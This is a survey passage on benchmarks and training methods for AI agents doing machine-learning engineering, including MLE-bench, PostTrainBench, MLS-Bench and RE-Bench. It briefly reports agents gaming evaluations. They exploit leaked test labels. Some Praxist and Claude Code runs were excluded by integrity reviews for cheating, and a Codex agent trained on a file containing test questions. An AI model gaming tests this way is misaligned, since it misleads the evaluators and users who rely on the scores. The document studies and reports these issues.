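Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt earns the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from hours of computing. AceGRPO therefore favours exercises with a high value of σ(1 − μ). Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give about 0.11, while four rewards of 0.9 or four failures give zero. The trained model, Ace-30B, produced a valid submission for every task in MLE-bench Lite, and its medal rate was 24 percentage points higher than before training.

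*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on longer stretches of work. It starts with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and first trains it to imitate recorded sessions of stronger models. The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 37.9% to 47.0% after training on general coding sessions, and to 62.1% after training on sessions of machine-learning and scientific tasks.

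Reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.7%. The program treats everything the model does between two experimental results as one unit with a single reward, so training can begin before a 12-hour attempt is over. The reward is −1 if the model's code crashes, about −0.4 for a valid submission without a medal, 1 for bronze or silver and 2 for gold, with a small bonus or penalty depending on whether the score improved. Two more conventional methods, which scored whole attempts, left the model at 56.1% and 60.6%, no better than before reinforcement learning.

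The rewards use the same kind of medal thresholds as the benchmark, so some of the gain might be specific to Kaggle. But the training data excluded the test competitions, and the model also improved on tasks from published scientific papers. It beat the published result by more than 10% on five of ten such tasks, while the original model did so on none.

### Do specialised scaffolds still matter?

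Du and colleagues compared how most of their models performed in the scaffold they built for MLExpert and in a general coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex. They took the coding-agent results for Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol from another study and ran the other tests themselves. The table gives medal rates on MLE-bench Lite.

| Language model | MLExpert's scaffold | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
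| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% |

The specialised scaffold did better with five models, worse with three and equally well with one, for an average lead of about 2 points. Each competition is worth 4.5 points, and the five large models from other developers have only one reported result in each scaffold, so most of these differences could be chance. The choice of language model mattered far more. Training alone, with the number of parameters unchanged, added 35 points in MLExpert's own scaffold and 27 in Claude Code.

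MLExpert's scaffold also lets the language model choose its next step, so this comparison doesn't test a fixed search like AIDE's. The scaffold mainly adds tools for keeping track of experiments, which Claude Code and Codex can partly replace with ordinary files. An older scaffold can still limit a model's results. With Gemini 3.0 Pro and one GPU, AIRA2 won medals in 41.1% of its 30 competitions in 24 hours, compared with 25.8% for the system from Toledo and colleagues' study. Seven more GPUs raised AIRA2's medal rate to 57.8%, and switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 72.2%.

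Better models probably account for well over half of the improvement since 2024. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues needed specially designed operators and a tree search to reach 47.7% on MLE-bench Lite. In the table above, four of the five large models reached 68–77% in a general coding agent, with no search policy designed for machine learning. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in Toledo and colleagues' system also raised its medal rate on the hardest MLE-bench tasks from 20.0% to 31.1%, according to a test in *MARS*. By comparison, redesigned scaffolds added about 8 points in Toledo and colleagues' study and 15 in the one-GPU comparison with AIRA2.

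These figures can't be used to divide the gain exactly between models and scaffolds, because the studies used different competitions, hardware and time limits. Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds too, and they have improved alongside the models. Newer models may also know more about these public competitions. Nobody has published an experiment that tests every pairing of 2024 and 2026 models with 2024 and 2026 scaffolds, which would show how much of the gain comes from each and how much appears only when both are new.

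Training also teaches the model skills that the scaffold would otherwise supply. AIDE needed a rule to make it debug a failed script, whereas MLExpert learned when to debug from examples and rewards. Models can also write scaffolds. Du and colleagues asked MLExpert to design one to help GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, solve competition mathematics problems. On problems not used in the design, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 43.7%, though it used about eight calls per problem instead of one. With a scaffold designed by the untrained Qwen model, its accuracy reached only 23.3%.

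## Judging agents by Kaggle competitions

Most of the medal rates in the previous section come from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering. On Kaggle, teams compete for the best score on test rows whose labels they can't see. *MLE-bench* turns 75 finished Kaggle competitions into tasks that an agent can attempt offline, then compares the agent's score with the original human leaderboard.

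### How the benchmark works

The researchers started with 5,673 finished competitions. They dropped the ones in Kaggle's less carefully vetted "community" category and screened the remaining 586 by hand, keeping 75. They sorted these by how long an experienced engineer would need to write a sensible solution, not counting model training time.

| Tier | Engineer's time | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
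| Low (also called MLE-bench Lite) | Under 2 hours | 22 |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 |
| High | Over 10 hours | 15 |

Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret after a competition ends. When it does, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10% of the rows. For example, one Low competition, on predicting the properties of transparent conductors, originally had 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows. In MLE-bench, an agent trains on 2,160 of those training rows and predicts the other 240, so its place on the leaderboard depends on different rows from the ones used to score people. The researchers checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, but a few of the new sets are very small. The test set for a competition on kidney tissue has three samples, and the one for a competition on reading ancient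 scrolls has one.

The agent works in a container with the data, the competition's description, 36 processor cores and one A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. It has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. The predictions must come from a model it has trained, and it may not look up other people's solutions. A local server checks the file's format but gives no score, so the agent has to hold out its own validation rows.

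One attempt at all 75 competitions can take 1,800 GPU-hours, and the benchmark's maintainers recommend at least three attempts. Many researchers therefore test only on Lite, where medal rates are usually higher.

### What counts as a medal

A submission earns the medal that its score would have won in the original competition. Kaggle's thresholds depend on the number of teams:

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
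|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

The transparent-conductor competition had 879 teams, so a submission needs to reach rank 100 (the top 11.4%) for bronze, rank 50 for silver and rank 11 for gold. The gold cutoff is the top ten plus one place added for the number of teams. A competition on detecting insults had only 50 teams, so rank 20 was enough for bronze and rank 5 for gold. An agent that beats 70% of the teams would win bronze in the insult competition but finish far below the bronze cutoff in the conductor competition.

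The medal rate counts bronze, silver and gold equally. It is a demanding measure, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. But they competed against people with the same tools, whereas an agent can use a recent pretrained model in a competition from 2013.

### The first results, in 2024

The best system Chan and colleagues tested was AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, which won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. It won medals in 34.3% of Low-tier competitions, 8.8% of Medium and 10.0% of High. AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of all competitions, and two general-purpose scaffolds with the same model did worse.

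The researchers also measured how much repeated attempts would help. If an agent makes n attempts at a competition and c of them win a medal, the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one medal is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts won a medal. A single attempt then has a 25% chance, but with eight attempts the chance is 1 − 495/12,870, or 96%. Averaged over the 75 competitions, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% with eight attempts.

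A user would probably gain less from eight attempts, because the formula gives full credit if any attempt wins a medal, as if someone had graded them all and kept the best. The materials scientist would have to choose among her eight models by their validation scores, and might not pick the best.

Giving GPT-4o 100 hours per competition raised its medal rate slightly, to 11.8%. The number of medals sometimes fell during these longer runs because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning script with one it wrongly judged to be better. Extra hardware made no clear difference. The medal rate was 9.1% without a GPU and 10.2% with two, and the researchers found no sign in the logs they read that the agent had used the second GPU.

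All the competitions are public, and winners often explain their methods on Kaggle, so a language model may have learned good solutions in training. To check for this, Chan and colleagues measured the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token of a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, since models usually give higher probabilities to text from their training data. These probabilities did not correlate with GPT-4o's results. The researchers also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and the medal rate only fell from 8.5% to 8.4%.

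These tests are reassuring about GPT-4o in 2024, but they don't cover later models, which may have seen more of the solutions and can make better use of them. It is also worrying that, in the original results, the agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but rarely in later ones. This may be entirely because the later competitions are often harder, but people have also had less time to publish and discuss solutions to them.

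### The leaderboard up to April 2026

The benchmark's maintainers publish a leaderboard of results that developers send in. Some of its entries, as of April 2026, show how quickly the medal rate rose:

| Date | System | Language model | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% |
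| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models from three companies | 77.8% |

The leaderboard's figure for AIDE differs slightly from the 16.9% in the original paper. Disarray has the highest medal rate, but the maintainers mark it as using known label leakage. The best unmarked entries are MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both with 61.3%.

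The maintainers list four competitions whose files give away test answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a stranger will grant an online request for a free pizza. One column contains the giver's username, so a name there shows that the request succeeded. An agent could use this leak without intending to cheat, because any program that looks for predictive columns would favour that column. The other three concern phone locations, kidney tissue and hand gestures.

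Four of the 75 competitions have listed leaks, and together they can add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate. Disarray leads the unmarked entries by about 16 points, so the listed leaks can explain at most a third of its lead. In the High tier, where only one of the 15 competitions has a listed leak, Disarray won medals in 71.1% of attempts and MLEvolve in 42.2%. Perhaps four language models together are much better than one, or perhaps Disarray also used leaks that nobody has listed. The mark depends on developers reporting what their agents did, so an unmarked entry may have benefited from leaks too.

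The maintainers have also found competitions with missing data or badly made test sets. They have left all these faults in place so that new results stay comparable with old ones, and ask developers to include the faulty competitions in their totals. They plan to release the corrections together as version 2. The systems published in August 2026 still used the original 75 competitions.

### ScienceFlow and Praxist

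*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that saves its whole working folder at each milestone and can return to any saved version. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent won medals in 54, 53 and 51 competitions in three runs, an average of 70.2% of the competitions. The best earlier result in the comparison was 65.3%, from MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the improvement came from the Medium tier, where *ScienceFlow* reports 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for MLEvolve.

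Six entries in the same comparison have a medal rate of 80.3% in the Lite tier. The tier may now be too easy to separate the best systems, or some of its remaining medals may be unattainable for reasons largely unrelated to skill.

ScienceFlow's 4.9-point lead over MLEvolve is uncertain. The four leaking competitions are worth more than that, so the order could depend on which system used the leaks. ScienceFlow also had two GPUs available, whereas the standard setup has one. Its developers estimate from their records that, with one GPU per competition, it would have won medals in 63.6% of the competitions, which would put it behind MLEvolve. This estimate may be too low, because a new run with one GPU might win some of the medals that the estimate leaves out.

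*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure for Praxist, a system from the company Sapient Intelligence. Praxist runs several agents in parallel and passes their findings on to the next round. The researchers compared it with Claude Code by running each system once on all 75 competitions, using the same pool of computers.

| Result | Praxist with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 |
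|---|---|---|
| Medals | 60 (80.0%) | 55 (73.3%) |
| Gold medals | 49 | 34 |
| Low tier | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Medium tier | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| High tier | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Cost of the language model | $3,054 | $38,370 |

The difference of five medals may come from how the researchers handled rule-breaking. For each competition, they reported Praxist's highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity review. In nine competitions, the review excluded the previous best attempt and everything related to it, so the researchers used a clean submission from elsewhere in the run. They screened Claude Code's results for severe cheating, after which five competitions had no score and counted as failures. If Claude Code had won medals with clean submissions in those five competitions, the two systems would have tied.

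A score chosen as the highest of several graded attempts is also closer to o1-preview's result with eight attempts than to its result with one. If Claude Code had only one graded submission per competition, this also tilts the comparison in Praxist's favour. The gap in cost is too large for these details to explain, though part of it reflects the prices of the two language models.

Li and colleagues don't compare either system with the public leaderboard, because developers produced those entries under different conditions. Both systems ran on H100 GPUs, which are much faster than A10s, with up to eight experiments at once per competition. For five competitions, the time limit was 36 hours instead of 24. Even so, Claude Code's result suggests that general coding agents can do well on both the full benchmark and Lite.

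Such reviews have become necessary since 2024, when Chan and colleagues checked the logs of medal-winning runs, compared the code with popular public solutions, and found no real violations. Li and colleagues, by contrast, rejected 90,423 of Praxist's attempts. A recent agent's medal rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone has checked its attempts this way.

Results on part of the benchmark need even more caution. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.7%, higher than Praxist's, but that is six medals in seven competitions. The researchers selected the seven from Lite to mix easy and hard ones, and ran the agent once on each. One more failure would have lowered the rate to 71.4%.

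### Medals or percentiles

Ko and colleagues argue that medal rates are a poor way to compare agents and prefer the average leaderboard percentile. In one of their experiments, which version did better depends on the measure. They ran AIDE alone and a version called Fusion, which uses MLE-World's predictions to combine four candidate scripts into a new one. Each version had three eight-hour runs on each of 17 Lite competitions, or 51 runs per version.

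| Measure | AIDE alone | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 (11.8%) | 3 (5.9%) |
| Medals of any kind | 11 (21.6%) | 11 (21.6%) |
| Valid submissions | 40 (78.4%) | 49 (96.1%) |
| Average percentile | 36.9 | 47.2 |

AIDE on its own won twice as many gold medals as Fusion, but Fusion had a much higher average percentile. Their medal rates, the usual measure, were equal. Fusion's average percentile was higher mainly because it failed less often. An invalid submission counts as zero in the average percentile, whereas in the medal rate it counts the same as a submission that narrowly misses bronze.

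The gold medals also came from very few competitions. Ko and colleagues tested six versions of the agent, which won 31 gold medals between them, 17 of them in the competition on insults, which had 50 teams. Nine of the 17 competitions produced no medals. In one of these, on recognising birds from recordings, the average percentile ranged from 0 for some versions to 36.6 for the best, a large difference that has no effect on the medal rate.

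On crowded leaderboards, tiny differences in score can decide a medal. In a competition on finding cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect score of 1. Bronze goes to the top 10%, or about 122 teams, so any score below 1 wins no medal. A submission with 0.99996 ranks at the 88th percentile, though no user of the model would notice the difference between it and a perfect one. The benchmark's maintainers list three other competitions in which the best score is barely higher than the median.

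Crowding affects percentiles too. In a competition on converting written English to its spoken form, such as "5 kg" to "five kilograms", an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. But crowding distorts an average over many competitions less than it distorts a medal that depends on one threshold. The average percentile is the better measure for comparing two agents on a small set of tasks, because every result affects it. The medal rate is still useful for comparing with older work, which often reports nothing else.

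The materials scientist needs the raw score on her own test rows to judge how large her errors will be, because neither measure would show her that. Medals depend on how well the human teams did, so an agent can win one with a model that is too inaccurate for her purpose, or miss one with a model that is more than good enough. MLE-bench records raw scores too, but they can't be averaged across competitions with different metrics.

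### Medical imaging

High medal rates on MLE-bench don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) builds a benchmark from 20 medical-imaging challenges. As in MLE-bench, the agent has to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions within limits on time and computing power. The paper tests AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, beating almost none of the human entries.

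The same scaffolds had done far better on Kaggle competitions. R&D-Agent with GPT-5, for instance, had won medals in 35.1% of the competitions in MLE-bench. Kenia and colleagues blame the failures on a lack of medical knowledge and on weak engineering. Medical imaging often requires long training runs, large and complex data, and specialised preparation.

In Chan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, results already differed by type of task. o1-preview won medals in 43% of attempts at signal processing and 19% of attempts at tabular problems. It won medals in only 3% of attempts at three-dimensional segmentation, and none in object detection or ordinary image segmentation (marking the outline of something in an image). Detection and segmentation are common tasks in medical imaging, so the gap between the two benchmarks may have more to do with the kind of work than with memorised Kaggle solutions,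 although both could contribute.

The agents in ReX-MLE are older than ScienceFlow, Praxist and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, so its results don't show how these newer systems would do. MLE-bench itself gives some indirect evidence, because it includes several medical-imaging competitions. Li and colleagues report these raw scores, where higher is better:

| Competition | Claude Code | Praxist |
|---|---|---|
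| Outlining the stomach and intestines in scans | 0.627 | 0.872 |
| Detecting breast cancer | 0.472 | 0.275 |
| Predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours | 0.534 | 0.659 |

Both newer systems completed these tasks, but neither did consistently better than the other. In the brain-tumour competition, Claude Code's model scored close to 0.5 AUC, which is what guessing gives, so it had learned almost nothing useful. The cause may be the data more than the agent, since the scans might contain little information about the genetic feature. Running the newer systems on the 20 challenges in ReX-MLE would be a better test of whether agents have caught up in medical imaging.

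## Judging agents against human experts on research engineering

Besides building predictive models like those in Kaggle competitions, AI researchers write GPU code, fine-tune language models and invent training methods. Since 2024, several benchmarks have tested agents on this kind of work, comparing them with human experts or the best published methods. Most of the tasks still have an automatic score, so they measure research engineering, which means getting experiments to run and improving the result. Research judgement, such as recognising that an idea has failed, is harder to measure.

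### RE-Bench in 2024

METR's RE-Bench contains seven problems from AI research and development, including the GPU and GPT-2 tasks mentioned earlier and one involving an agent for programming contests in Rust. METR gave the problems to human experts and to AIDE running OpenAI's o1-preview. According to Jiang and colleagues, the experts came from companies such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and from universities such as Stanford and MIT.

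Averaged over the seven problems, AIDE overtook the experts within six hours, but they later caught up, so the ranking depended on when METR compared them. AIDE had an early advantage because a language model can write a complete solution in minutes, which let it try many ideas while the experts were still on their first few. Its greedy search policy held it back later. On the Rust problem, for instance, it kept patching the same solution.

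AIDE's best result was on the GPU problem. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and its speed depends heavily on details such as how it moves data between kinds of memory. AIDE wrote its kernel in Triton, a language for GPU code, and beat nine experts who had 64 hours. The problem suited AIDE well because a kernel is short and its running time is a precise score that can be measured quickly, so an agent that tries many variants has a good chance of finding a fast one. Jiang and colleagues developed AIDE, but METR ran the comparison.

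### Many short attempts or one long one

An agent can also use its time differently from a person. Suppose it has 32 hours for a problem with scores from 0 to 1. It could work for 32 hours without a break, or it could start afresh every two hours and keep the best of its 16 solutions. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best of k attempts is

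μ + σeₖ

where eₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. In this made-up example, σ is 0.3 throughout, and the average attempt gets worse as it gets shorter:

| Attempts | Length of each | Average score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 hours | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 0.45 | 0.76 |
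| 16 | 2 hours | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 30 minutes | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Two-hour attempts give the best result, although on average they score only half as much as the long attempt. The agent could also finish all of them in two hours by using 16 computers. A person would gain less from starting over, because she would remember her previous attempt and tend to repeat it.

The calculation assumes that a short attempt can occasionally succeed. If a problem needs six hours of groundwork, all 16 attempts will fail. The calculation also assumes that the agent can tell which solution is best. That is easy for a kernel, which anyone can time again, but harder when solutions are judged by a noisy validation score.

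### Training a language model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, which turns a base language model, trained only to continue text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and one H100 GPU for ten hours, but no training data or starter code. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and a language model reviews each run for cheating. A run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

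In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a coding dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test problems and started training on 203,178 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. At that speed it would have needed about 15 hours, more than the entire time budget. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing configuration file and scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The language-model fees came to $4.62.

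Rank and colleagues paired four base models with seven benchmarks. Their overall score gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's own developers post-trained. Benchmarks on which official post-training helps less therefore count for more. The best agent was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. These are average scores over the four base models, in percent:

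| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
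| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the base models' average score, but the second column makes this less impressive. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt correct much of that without training. The agent's training did clearly better than those examples only on function calling, where the model must write a correct command for another program.

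The most striking comparison with human engineers also came from function calling, where Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had far less computing power than Google, but it had an easier job because it trained for one benchmark while Google was building a general assistant. The result needs some caution because the same agent often trained on a file labelled "train" that contained this benchmark's test questions. Rank and colleagues used a reviewer that should have caught such runs, but they acknowledge that it can make mistakes.

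More time helped only up to a point. Agents averaged 10–12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth hour. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth. Although the agents were free to choose a method, they nearly always used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and spent their effort on the data and hyperparameters.

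Newer models do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports PostTrainBench results for individual base models. On one of them, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model and the official version. The model it trained scored 93.5% on function calling, compared with 84.0% for the official version, but only 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2%. Developers have also begun to train language models specifically for this work, using collections of practice tasks like the one in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

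### Inventing a method

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench with a standard recipe, whereas *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent new methods. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent can edit only one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimiser, a loss function or part of a network. The agent sees the code of at least three human methods, including the strongest that the researchers could reproduce, and its own method must work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

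The scores are comparable across tasks because the human methods define the scale. If a metric has a best possible value b, the score for a result x is

((x − f) / (b − f))^γ

where f is the result of the worst human method and γ is the exponent that gives the best human method a score of 0.5. Suppose the human methods range from 70% to 90% accuracy, and the maximum is 100%. Then γ is about 1.71. A new method with 85% accuracy scores 0.31, and one with 92% scores 0.59. To combine the settings, Lyu and colleagues take a geometric mean, which punishes a method that fails in one of them. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33.

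On a scale of 0 to 100, the best human methods average 42.6. This is below 50 because the best method on one metric is often not the best on another. Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with 34.9 and GPT-5.4 with 27.8. The human standard is high because it represents the strongest published work in each area, and an agent had only 20 actions per task. Opus 4.6 beat the human average in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation. However, the agents had access to the best human code, and their changes usually made it worse.

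Experts who read the agents' submissions found that most recombined parts of the human methods. New mechanisms were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why those mechanisms should work. When Lyu and colleagues asked for ordinary engineering improvements instead of a new method, the weaker models' scores rose, while those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same.

Larger budgets didn't solve the problem. Drawing many independent proposals, as in the 16-attempt example, improved results on easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, neither more proposals nor longer exploration reached the human level. An evolutionary search raised the score in the settings the agent could see but lowered it in a hidden one.

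In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues had the agents plan their own use of computing power. On five tasks about training language models, agents normally got three full-sized tests with a model of 345 million parameters. Here they could spend the computing power of the first two on smaller tests instead. Training a model of 51 million parameters on the same amount of text takes about 15% as much computing power, so an agent could run 13 small tests and still have its full-sized one. Four of the five agents got worse results with this freedom. GPT-5.4 improved, although it used little of the budget. Successive halving allocates computing power by a fixed rule, and on these tasks such a rule might have served most of the agents better than their own plans.

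### Anthropic's training-code task

The fastest reported progress is on a task with a fixed goal and results that can be tested quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

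These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. The size of a speedup depends on how slow the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as the speedup of real training runs, because engineers have usually optimised that code already. The rise from 3 to 52 times is more informative, since the task stayed the same. The human figure is less useful as an upper limit, because a person given a week might also get well past 4 times.

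Anthropic also describes a more open-ended project, in which agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the score. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

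### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) replaced the automatic score with expert review in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent. Because the original papers were not yet public, the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the originals then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

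One question was about the personas language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, no longer resemble the data it learned from. A materials scientist might need such a detector when moving from oxides to metal alloys. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls, additional GPU credit, and full internet access.

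The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing folder. The only technical fault they couldn't resolve was a bug in the agent software. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers failed review, with the personas paper scoring 2 and the TabPFN paper scoring 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, decided to write a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. A few failed detectors don't show that no detector can work, and Viet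 Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the agent's conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying another approach. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

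Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place, an improvement over the artificial ones Opus had mostly used. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper also made no new contribution.

Two research questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them toward negative results. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a view these results support. They disclose this and have published the reviews. The faults the reviewers describe, such as exceeding the page limit and drawing a general conclusion from a few failed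 tests, don't depend much on a reviewer's taste.

Anthropic also reports a gap in judgement between its models and its researchers, though its interests might favour the opposite conclusion. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had Claude models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

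The two groups disagree more about how much this matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. For now, it seems reasonable to trust an agent with a well-defined engineering goal and have an expert interpret its results.

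### Tasks outside any fixed search space

A fixed AutoML pipeline such as AutoGluon could not do any of the tasks in this section. The kernel problem has no column to predict, and its solution is a faster program. In PostTrainBench, the agent has to find or make the training data itself. In MLS-Bench, it has to invent a new method, which agents still do poorly.

Classical search can help only after a person or an agent has written a working program and decided which parts can vary. TPE could tune the learning rate of an agent's post-training script, much as it tuned the 14 settings in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. A search could also try different block sizes for a finished kernel.

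The materials scientist doesn't need this ability for her table of bulk moduli. She would need it if, for example, her graph neural network were too slow because nobody had written an efficient kernel for it.

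## Choosing between a fixed tool and an agent

For her table of bulk moduli, the materials scientist can choose between AutoGluon, a tabular foundation model and an agent. A fair comparison would give all three the same rows, hardware and time, repeat every run, and score the predictions on hidden data. Few published comparisons come close. Most studies of agents compare them only with other agents, and some of those that include a fixed tool give it little time or use an old version.

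Cost is part of the reason. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tested three agents on nine tabular competitions and repeated each experiment ten times, which took more than a thousand two-hour runs. The study used only GPT-5-mini because a frontier model such as Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### AIDE and H2O in 2024

In February 2024, Jiang and colleagues compared AIDE, running GPT-4 Turbo, with H2O AutoML on 16 tabular Kaggle competitions. On average, AIDE beat 51.4% of the human entrants, a person working with ChatGPT beat 41.2%, and H2O beat 35.3%. AIDE beat the median entrant in eight competitions, and H2O did so in three.

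The conditions probably favoured AIDE, which Jiang and colleagues developed themselves. They gave H2O ten minutes to search for a model in each competition. AIDE makes 20 attempts by default, so it may have taken much longer. GPT-4 Turbo's training data may also have included solutions to the competitions. Two of AIDE's three best results were in old practice competitions with many public solutions, one on predicting bike rentals and the other on predicting house prices. Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between AIDE's results and how recent a competition was, but they acknowledge the risk that the training data included solutions.

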